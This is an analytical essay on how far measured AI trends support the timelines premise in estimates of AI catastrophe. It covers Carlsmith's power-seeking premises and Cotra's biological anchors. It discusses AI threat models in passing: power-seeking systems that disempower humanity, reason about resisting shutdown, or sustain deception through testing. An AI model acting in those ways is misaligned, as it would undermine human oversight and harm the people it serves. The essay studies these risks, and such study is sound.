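# How far measured trends support the timelines premise in estimates of AI catastrophe

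## What the timelines premise claims and what could support it

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI are usually a single probability that AI will kill everyone, or permanently take control of the future from humans, by a date such as 2070 or 2100. Many forecasters calculate it by splitting the scenario into several premises, giving each a probability and multiplying them. The first is usually the timelines premise, which states that AI of a given capability will exist, or will at least be feasible to build, by a given date. Forecasters choose different capabilities, but a common choice is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

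The timelines premise is about a future date, so forecasters have to use some judgement to get to it from records of past trends. People often treat it as the empirical part of these estimates because researchers have tracked for years how much computation goes into training AI models, how efficiently the models use it, and how long the tasks they can complete are. There is no comparable record for AI systems taking over the world.

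### A chain of premises

In one well-known example, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises that lead from the feasibility of powerful AI agents by 2070 (65 percent, in Carlsmith's judgement) to an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each later premise gets a probability on the supposition that all the earlier ones are true. For premises A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, with the bar standing for "given", the calculation is

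P(catastrophe) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

The timelines premise is A₁. The product cannot exceed A₁'s probability, and halving that probability halves the product if the other factors stay the same.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give the chain two branches. Their p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a set period, with a stricter definition than the usual one: machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans. Then p₂ is the probability that such AI takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ that an AI with good goals at the start cannot be corrected when something later goes wrong. The result is

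p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Both branches contain p₁, the probability that transformative AI arrives. If all four probabilities are one half, the formula gives 19 percent. If transformative AI is certain to arrive and the other three probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, it gives 20 percent. So two people can roughly agree on the total while disagreeing a good deal about timing. Across Growiec and Prettner's nine scenarios, p₁ varies by a factor of five and the final probability by a factor of nearly ten thousand. They chose those numbers to match published totals, and they know of no survey that has asked experts for the separate factors. Still, the scenarios suggest that most of the disagreement about catastrophe is about the later premises.

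Carlsmith lists several problems with multiplying the premises' probabilities. People may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, because it is hard to imagine really having learned that the earlier ones are true. People also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the product. And a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true, so the product is a lower bound. The first problem doesn't apply to the timelines premise, which comes first, but the timeline affects the later premises. AI that arrives in 2030 leaves less time for safety research than AI that arrives in 2065, and it probably resembles today's systems more. A forecaster who moves the expected date earlier should therefore reconsider the later probabilities too.

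### Three grounds for a probability

Any number for these premises needs a justification. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways.

The inductive approach relies on past observations. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. The approach works better the more closely past cases resemble the new one. The resemblance is very close for coin tosses, fairly close for car accidents, and much weaker for wars and treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that no reference class exists for extinction caused by AI. They find that none of the proposed candidates, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, is relevant to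 whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff (2023) nonetheless collected sets of events of which an AI takeover might plausibly be a typical member, and offered the resulting probabilities as a starting point for readers to adjust by intuition.

Estimating a probability deductively requires a trustworthy model of how the event would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroid impacts. Astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate how much energy an impact would need to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No such theory exists for AI. Some forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra in her work on biological anchors, assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. They must also assume how much computation the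 brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions "far more tenuous" than the asteroid ones.

That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. A good track record might make it credible, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, showing that this person does worse than a perfect forecaster would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

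*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates a similar problem with a die. Suppose you have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face in six has a star, and as many as four could. Extrapolating from the faces you have seen gives an estimate of one in three, which lies between those bounds. The gap between one sixth and four sixths comes from ignorance about the die, and calculating the odds of a roll more carefully will not close it. Lohn expects this kind of ignorance to dominate questions of AI catastrophe for some time.

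### Timing as a separate question

The natural reply is that these objections concern the end of the chain, and that the timelines premise is a separate question with years of data behind it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats the two separately. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, refers readers to one forecast for when AI will begin to improve itself and to another for how far that will take it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes a "fairly robust exponential trend" over six years in the length of the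 tasks AI can complete.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They call forecasting AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful" than forecasting extinction, because milestones are not unique events and past success at forecasting them gives some reason to trust new forecasts. Their argument about rare events is also much weaker against a premise that forecasters consider 65 percent likely.

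Narayanan and Kapoor dispute whether the milestones mean much. When they wrote, forecasters on the public platform Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought policymakers could learn very little from it, since exam results do not even show whether AI will replace workers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argues more broadly that data can inform estimates of existential risk but are mostly unreliable in the range that matters.

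So the reply is right that forecasters have inductive support for claims about measured quantities. But the premise is about a capability, and people who know the same measurements still draw different conclusions. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, the *AI 2027* team expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual change like that brought by earlier technologies.

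### The quantities that researchers measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters often count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a score that used to take 10²⁶, efficiency has risen tenfold. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts gains from better data and training techniques as well as from better algorithms.

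Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP after a tenfold gain in efficiency has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount that the base year's methods would have needed to match it. Effective compute is partly hypothetical because developers rarely train an old design at the new scale to check that amount.

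Time horizon measures what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, meaning it succeeded around half the time at tasks that would take a human engineer that long. The model may finish such tasks much faster than the engineer.

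A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year has a doubling time of ln 2 / ln g years. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles about every five months.

### The four parts of a trend-based forecast

To get from such a quantity to a date, a forecaster needs four things: a measured series up to the present; a continuation assumption about whether the trend will keep its old rate, speed up or slow down; a link between the measured quantity and the capability that matters; and a threshold, the value at which that capability is supposed to be present. The forecasts in the following sections can be divided into these four parts, and it matters whether each part was measured or judged.

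An invented series shows how much hangs on the last three. Say that an index of AI ability stood at 1 at the start of 2020 and has doubled every year since, so that it stood at 64 at the start of 2026. A forecaster proposes that transformative AI arrives at 1,024. With a steady doubling time,

arrival date = present date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The index needs four more doublings, and the answer is 2030. The same seven data points also fit the other dates in this table.

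| Assumption | Doublings still needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling a year, threshold 1,024 | 4 | 2030 |
| Each new doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last | 4 | 2028 |
| Growth slows to one doubling every two years | 4 | 2034 |
| One doubling a year, threshold eight times higher | 7 | 2033 |
| Slower growth and the higher threshold | 7 | 2040 |

Errors in the data matter less here. If the true value in 2026 was 32 rather than 64, steady growth reaches the threshold one year later. An error in the threshold shifts the date by one doubling time for every factor of two. An error about future growth lengthens or shortens the whole wait. An error about how the index relates to the capability can have the same effect as a higher threshold, if real work requires a higher score than the forecaster thought. It can also leave the forecast with no date, if the index could rise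 forever without the capability appearing.

The past record only loosely constrains the assumption that the trend will continue. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper behind METR's time-horizon work, extrapolates that AI will reach a time horizon of 167 hours, one month of human work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. When METR fitted the trend to 2024 and 2025 alone, the date came about two and a half years earlier. An accelerating trend is even harder to forecast. One of the researchers explained in the comments on METR's post that the paper left out such a forecast because it would depend heavily on prior beliefs, since nobody knows whether each doubling should come 10 percent faster or 20. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) raises its median forecast for the end of 2026 to 24 hours, from the somewhat under 20 that the trend implied, because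 recent growth might be faster.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that every exponential trend eventually flattens, as the airspeed record did at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. But forecasters have often predicted the flattening too early. United Nations projections, for example, repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off, and the rates kept falling. For someone who knows nothing about the mechanism behind a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, a trend that has run for *a* years has a probability of *a* / (*a* + *s*) of running at least *s* more. Applied to the seven years of rapid AI progress since 2019, this gives even odds of at least seven more years and a 22 percent chance of an end within two. This is thin inductive reasoning that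 depends on the choice of start date and probability distribution. Alexander calls the start date somewhat arbitrary and is unsure how to interpret the distribution for AI.

Lindy's Law has no bearing on the link, which is often the weakest of the four parts. METR (2026) reports that time horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, a gap of five to seven doublings. If both kinds of task improve at a little under two doublings a year, a milestone that requires the visual tasks will arrive three or four years later than the software trend suggests. For some abilities, no trend has been measured. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander relies on the time-horizon trend for what it covers and adds that, subjectively, abilities such as situational awareness seem to be improving about as fast. Participants in the discussions behind *A model-based approach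 to AI existential risk* felt that existing forecasts of general AI could not easily be adapted to Carlsmith's milestone, which requires AI that plans and that understands what power would let it do.

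## Joseph Carlsmith's 65 percent by 2070

Carlsmith wrote his report in 2021 as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. His version of the timelines premise is a useful starting point because he defines the AI he has in mind in some detail, and more than thirty other people have since given their own probabilities for the same premises.

### The six premises

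Carlsmith forecasts APS systems, meaning systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Each of his premises has a deadline of 2070, and each probability is conditional on the premises above it.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
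| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

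The timelines premise is that "it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems," so it can be true even if nobody builds one.

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at "some set of tasks" that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system can consist of many smaller ones working together, but it should come close to automating the tasks fully. He deliberately set this bar below human-level AI and superintelligence, and he admits that it is imprecise. The more precise threshold he favours is much higher and requires machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

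Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Carlsmith's example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system can use any algorithm, as long as it is close enough to a planner that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not qualify, because it isn't using the plan to choose its own actions.

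A system has strategic awareness if the model of the world it uses to make plans is good enough to predict what would follow if it gained or kept various kinds of power over people and its surroundings. Roughly, the system could work out the consequences of resisting a shutdown about as well as a person could.

### Where the 65 percent comes from

Carlsmith spends less than a page on the probability of this premise and refers readers to four kinds of sources for the evidence.

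One of the figures Carlsmith quotes comes from his colleague Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, a forecast based on compute, which put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at more than 65 percent. It is the only figure he quotes from a model that extrapolates trends in AI itself.

He also names two reports by other colleagues but quotes no figure from either. Tom Davidson's starts from base rates, meaning how often comparable research efforts have succeeded, and David Roodman's extrapolates the long-run growth of the world economy. A reader can't tell how much either report affected Carlsmith's estimate.

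In a survey of AI experts published in 2017, the median expert gave a probability of more than 30 or more than 50 percent, depending on the wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. When experts were asked about the "full automation of labor" by the same year, the figures fell to 3 and 10 percent. The two milestones sound almost the same, and Carlsmith thinks the inconsistency is a reason not to give the specific numbers much weight.

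In April 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a median probability of 54 percent to human-machine intelligence parity by 2040, and a median date of 2038 for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence (AGI). These forecasts suggest a probability well above 65 percent by 2070, though their milestones are defined differently from Carlsmith's.

None of the four is a forecast of APS systems, and Carlsmith has no formula for combining them. He writes that the 65 percent comes mainly from "my own subjective forecast of the trajectory of AI progress", which draws on his colleagues' investigations and on expert and personal opinion. He can imagine going somewhat lower, but thinks a probability below about 10 percent would be "weirdly confident". He also warns that the people he talks to most about AI risk tend to be worried about it already. This warning applies to some of the evidence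 here, since three of the reports came from the organisation where he worked.

Carlsmith's timelines premise contains no measured series, no assumption that a trend will continue, and no numerical threshold of its own. It draws on measured trends in AI through Cotra's model, which has its own assumptions, and otherwise rests on Carlsmith's judgement.

### What the premise does to the total

Suppose that Carlsmith became certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and changed nothing else. The product would be

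1.00 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 7.9 percent

Raising the timelines premise from 65 percent to 100 percent, with the other premises unchanged, would raise Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe from 5.1 percent to about 7.9 percent. Lowering it to 10 percent, the lowest answer he considers sensible, would reduce the estimate to 0.8 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, so nearly all the room for a higher estimate is in the later premises.

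In May 2022 he added a note that his overall probability had risen to more than 10 percent, without giving revised figures for the separate premises. Setting the timelines premise to 100 percent would have raised the product only to 8 percent, so he had probably also become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or about catastrophes that don't fit the chain, which he had originally put at perhaps one or two percentage points.

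Holding the later premises fixed is artificial, because their probabilities depend on when APS systems become feasible. Carlsmith gives only 40 percent to the premise about the difficulty of alignment, partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress". If APS systems are feasible in 2027, researchers will have had six of those years. There would also be four decades before the 2070 deadline in which companies could deploy the systems and lose control of them, compared with two years if the systems first become feasible in 2068.

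Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. If an early arrival made the timelines premise certain, and also raised alignment difficulty from 40 to 60 percent and disempowerment from 40 to 50 percent, the product would be about 15 percent, nearly three times the original. The change in the timelines premise accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the other two increases together account for a factor of 1.9.

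Some of these changes could be downward. Carlsmith expects people to be better at correcting failures if AI improves gradually, because they will have seen smaller failures first. Someone who thinks early APS systems would be only slightly better than people, and only at a handful of tasks, could reasonably lower the probability of disempowerment.

### What other people said

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of the draft, and twelve are public. Four of the reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Six others, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, have written or worked on AI risk or forecasting. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. The table omits the computer scientist's answer on timelines because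 it is ambiguous.

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | over 77% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 2% |

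The median of the eleven answers on timelines is 65 percent, the same as Carlsmith's. These answers are a poor guide to the overall estimates of catastrophe. Thorstad and Kokotajlo are two points apart on timelines, but their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of about three million. Wallace and the engineer are at opposite ends of the table, but both put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent.

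Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gives the clearest explanation among the sceptics about timing. He thought most of the difficulty was in strategic awareness, because he expected the long-range planning it involves to be much harder to build than a human-level language model. He therefore gave APS systems a substantially lower probability than very powerful AI in general. Carlsmith replied that he, too, was forecasting something more advanced than a human-level language model, so they agreed about which would come first but disagreed about the size of the gap.

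The same belief made Aschenbrenner more hopeful about safety. If the dangerous systems come quite a bit later than simpler ones, researchers will by then have more experience and better AI tools to help them. His low figure for the timelines premise and his optimism about alignment therefore both depend on this belief, and early APS systems would undermine both. Wallace made a similar objection. He suspected that working out how to build APS systems is closely connected with understanding their goals, which, if true, would make the systems harder to build and easier to align.

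At the other end, Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, had a median date of 2030. Because 2070 is 40 years after that, the remaining 23 percent has to cover the possibility that his overall view is wrong.

Garfinkel questioned the definition in his answers to the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, pointing out that individual people mostly don't do tasks like engineering on their own. Thousands of people with different skills, using a lot of software, developed the International Space Station. An "AI system" that automates such work might be a loose collection of programs, more like a company than a mind. Carlsmith agreed about engineering but wasn't sure how much the difference mattered. Garfinkel suggested a simpler test of whether a system can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that a system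 that only answers questions could pass. He added that he meant "advanced" relative to the world of 2021, so a system that could have gained a lot of power then still counts, even if everyone has better defences by the time it exists.

Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report. Twenty-one of them worked through the premises individually in September 2022. Their median for the timelines premise was 67.5 percent, but six gave 90 percent or more and four gave 15 percent or less. One gave separate answers for two readings of "strategic awareness".

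The forecasters then debated the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them, and by May 2023 the median had risen to 80 percent. ChatGPT came out between the two dates and may have changed some minds, but the debate and the new participants could also explain the rise.

Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) compares the May figures with his own. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did to the premises on timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, and much lower ones to all the later premises. For example, they gave 5 percent to disempowerment, where he had given 40. Their overall probability of catastrophe was 1 percent. He moved only a little towards them, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and because superforecasters have less of a track record on long-term questions. Neither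 reason has much to do with timelines, where moving towards the superforecasters would have meant raising his probability.

The same forecasters put AGI by 2070 at 40 percent, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the two estimates are compatible because the milestones differ, but he leaves open whether that difference justifies such a large gap. If it does, the choice of definition alone accounts for a difference of 40 percentage points. Only two of his reviewers, Wallace and Aschenbrenner, differ from him by at least that much, with estimates 55 and 40 points below his.

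### The definition and the AI of late 2026

Building an APS system would confirm the timelines premise by showing that such a system is possible, but the premise can't be refuted before 2070. For now, researchers can check how much of the APS definition current AI meets.

The agentic planning condition is plainly met. In 2021 Carlsmith already counted the game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero as planners. The coding agents of 2026 make a plan, write and run programs, look at the results and revise the plan, on tasks that can take a skilled person a day or more. Their goals usually end with the task, but Carlsmith doesn't require lasting goals. Under his definition, language models count as planners as long as treating them as planners predicts what they do, even if they only imitate planning, as some people hold.

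Whether AI systems already have advanced capability depends on how strictly one reads "some set of tasks". They meet a loose reading because they have proved mathematical results that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and mathematics is part of scientific research. There are also signs of superhuman skill in forecasting, which matters for strategy. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes someone who claimed to be using an AI forecaster to beat the stock market by 25 percent, and the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The blogger believes the claim but grants that the stock-market result could be luck, and a second-hand report of private profits is weak evidence.

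Current AI does not meet the strict reading, which requires it to nearly automate whole activities such as science or engineering. People still choose many of the problems and do most of the physical work, and METR's much shorter time horizons on visual computer tasks suggest that AI's ability remains uneven even in computer work. AI also clearly falls short of the higher threshold that Carlsmith favours, which requires machines to do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people.

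Strategic awareness is the hardest part to settle. Current language models can explain in detail what an AI could do with more computing power, or what would probably happen if it resisted being turned off. The definition also requires them to use this knowledge in planning, and ordinary work offers little evidence of whether they do. An agent repairing a program has no reason to think about power over humans. If it does so in a test that researchers designed to provoke such thoughts, it may be responding to the test.

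*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as related claims. One of its preconditions is situational awareness, meaning that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this more directly, for instance by asking a model to distinguish a test from real use, but a model could pass without understanding what power would let it do. On Aschenbrenner's reading, an APS system must plan well enough to keep up a deception through long testing and deployment, so anyone who shares that reading will want to see much more than either kind of knowledge.

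On the loosest reading, then, one can argue that APS systems are already feasible and that 65 percent is far too low. Carlsmith defined APS systems broadly enough to include some that might not be very threatening, and he asked readers to bear this in mind when choosing their probabilities. Someone who counts the AI of 2026 as an APS system can put the timelines premise at 100 percent, but the later premises are then about systems like today's, and the 40 percent for disempowerment needs a new justification.

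## Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

One of the figures behind Carlsmith's 65 percent came from a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. To estimate when transformative AI will arrive, Cotra (2020) asks in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* how much compute developers would need to train it with 2020 methods, and when somebody will be able to afford that much. She had in mind AI that raises economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3 percent a year to 30.

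Cotra's framework treats compute as the key bottleneck in AI progress, according to Epoch AI's summary. Nobody had trained a transformative AI system, so she estimated the compute needed from biology, using the computation in a human brain, a human childhood and all of animal evolution. She shared the work as a draft and warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the estimates were "very much in flux".

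### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate is that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She relied on an earlier study by Carlsmith, who estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells), each firing 0.1 to 2 times a second. Nobody knows how many FLOP one firing is equivalent to, but if it is one, the brain performs between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

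She then assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than evolved ones. A neural network that used this much computation, and was built like the largest networks of the time, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

The next step is to work out how much experience the network needs. Cotra used a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to past training runs:

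training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per second of the model's experience, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples. She took α to be about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience in each example, or how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. H is about one second for a model that predicts the next word of a text, but it could be years for a model that learns to run a company.

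Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She argued that it could be long because transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over many generations, so a developer might need months or years of experience per example to tell which of two models learns better. She also argued that the horizon could be shorter because people can reward promising steps without waiting for the outcome, developers can break long tasks into short pieces, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

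One of her illustrations mixes horizons from one second up to 32 years. A fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to the next, and so on. Cutting the share from 80 to 20 percent lengthens the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which raises the compute requirement by a factor of about 150,000.

### The six anchors

Three of Cotra's six anchors apply this formula to different horizons. She drew the boundaries "somewhat arbitrarily", giving each anchor three orders of magnitude. The short horizon runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds, the medium one up to a million seconds (1.7 weeks), and the long one up to a billion seconds (32 years). Her text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but that must be a slip, because her median of one year fits only a range starting at a million seconds. For the short horizon, multiplying 10¹⁶ FLOP per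 second by a median of 32 seconds and about 3 × 10¹³ examples gives roughly 10³¹ FLOP.

The genome anchor uses the same 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and a horizon of about five years, but far fewer parameters: 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, and human researchers might manage something similar. Cotra was sceptical. By her ordinary formula, training a network to learn new video games as quickly as a person would cost about $200 million, which could explain why nobody had done it. If genome size determined the cost, it would be under $3 million, and it would be strange that nobody had succeeded.

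The lifetime anchor does not use the formula. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, again "somewhat arbitrarily", because AI systems learn from much more data than people do. The language model GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a system that plays the computer game StarCraft, was trained on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of play.

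For the evolution anchor, Cotra counted the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a tiny worm that performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second, and supposed that 10²¹ of these were alive at any time. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviews criticisms of this figure and offers an alternative based on thermodynamics.

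Each anchor's compute requirement is a probability distribution several orders of magnitude wide, and some of these distributions put a fair amount of probability on compute that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra thought that if so little were enough, some company would already have trained transformative AI. She therefore assigned zero probability below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar for about $1 million, and reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10 percent, and the others hardly changed.

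| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, with 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own probabilities, which she set partly by estimating how likely a given amount of compute was to suffice. The long-horizon anchor was her cautious default. She thought there was an 80 percent chance that the compute it called for, or less, would be enough, though she could see how someone might say one third. She put the chance at 90 percent for the evolution anchor's compute or less, mainly because AI had already learned tasks like object recognition with vastly less computation than evolution used. By her estimates, AlphaStar's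 entire training took as much computation as all animals perform in a fraction of a second.

The combined median is very roughly 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP, within the medium-horizon anchor's range. Cotra assigns the remaining 10 percent of the probability to transformative AI not arriving this century.

### From a requirement to a date

The compute a developer can afford for one training run is the budget for that run multiplied by the FLOP a dollar buys. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) summarises Cotra's assumptions about both, along with her forecast of algorithmic progress.

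Cotra started from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and the cost to double every two years until 2040. After that, spending would grow more slowly until it reached 1 percent of the largest national economy, and then grow with that economy at about 3 percent a year. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

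On these assumptions, a dollar buys 256 times as much compute in 2040 as in 2020, and the largest training run costs about $180 billion. That pays for about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Better algorithms make each FLOP in 2040 as useful as between 50 and 1,000 FLOP in 2020, so the run is equivalent to between 2 × 10³² and 5 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is well above the median for the short horizon but below the median for the medium horizon.

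Cotra applied these projections to the whole distribution and estimated an 8 percent probability that someone could afford the necessary compute by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts puts the model's median at 2052, and Cotra said her own median was 2050. The model forecasts only when the compute becomes affordable, and developers would still have to decide to buy it and make the training work.

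Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested the projections by replacing some of them with superforecasters' forecasts from a 2022 tournament, while keeping the anchors unchanged. The superforecasters' answers implied that compute prices would halve every 4.1 years rather than 2.5, and that spending would start from $35 million in 2024 and double every 8.4 years. Their answers also implied faster algorithmic progress, with the compute needed halving every 1.6 years, though the question covered only image classification. With these inputs, the median moves from about 2050 to about 2090.

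When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly for the probability of transformative AI by 2070, their median answer was 3.75 percent. Cotra's model gave about 35 percent when run with the superforecasters' own inputs. But by 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had already shown that one of the superforecasters' figures, for the largest training run of 2024, was wrong.

### What an order of magnitude is worth

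The unadjusted lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ FLOP and the evolution anchor is 10⁴¹, a gap of 17 orders of magnitude. How many years that represents depends on the growth of effective compute. If it grows by a factor of g each year, then

years per order of magnitude = 1 ÷ log₁₀ g

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, which is close to recent estimates, each order of magnitude takes about 11 months. Cotra projected much slower growth. If compute prices halve every 2.5 years, spending doubles every 2 years, and better algorithms halve compute requirements every 2 years, effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year. If spending instead doubles every 2.5 years, an average that Hadshar gives for the whole period after 2025, and requirements halve every 3.5 years, it grows 2.1-fold a year.

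| Growth of effective compute | Time per order of magnitude | From 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | From 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-fold a year | 11 months | 16 years | 12 years |
| 2.6-fold a year (Cotra, faster) | 2.4 years | 40 years | 31 years |
| 2.1-fold a year (Cotra, slower) | 3.1 years | 52 years | 40 years |

The last column uses the medians that Cotra gave the two anchors after her adjustments. The choice of anchor can move the date by more than a decade even when compute grows quickly, and by three to five decades at her growth rates. The true gap in her model is even longer, because spending can't keep doubling for 40 years. A budget of $1 billion that doubled every two years would reach about $1,000 trillion after 40 years, far more than the world produces in a year.

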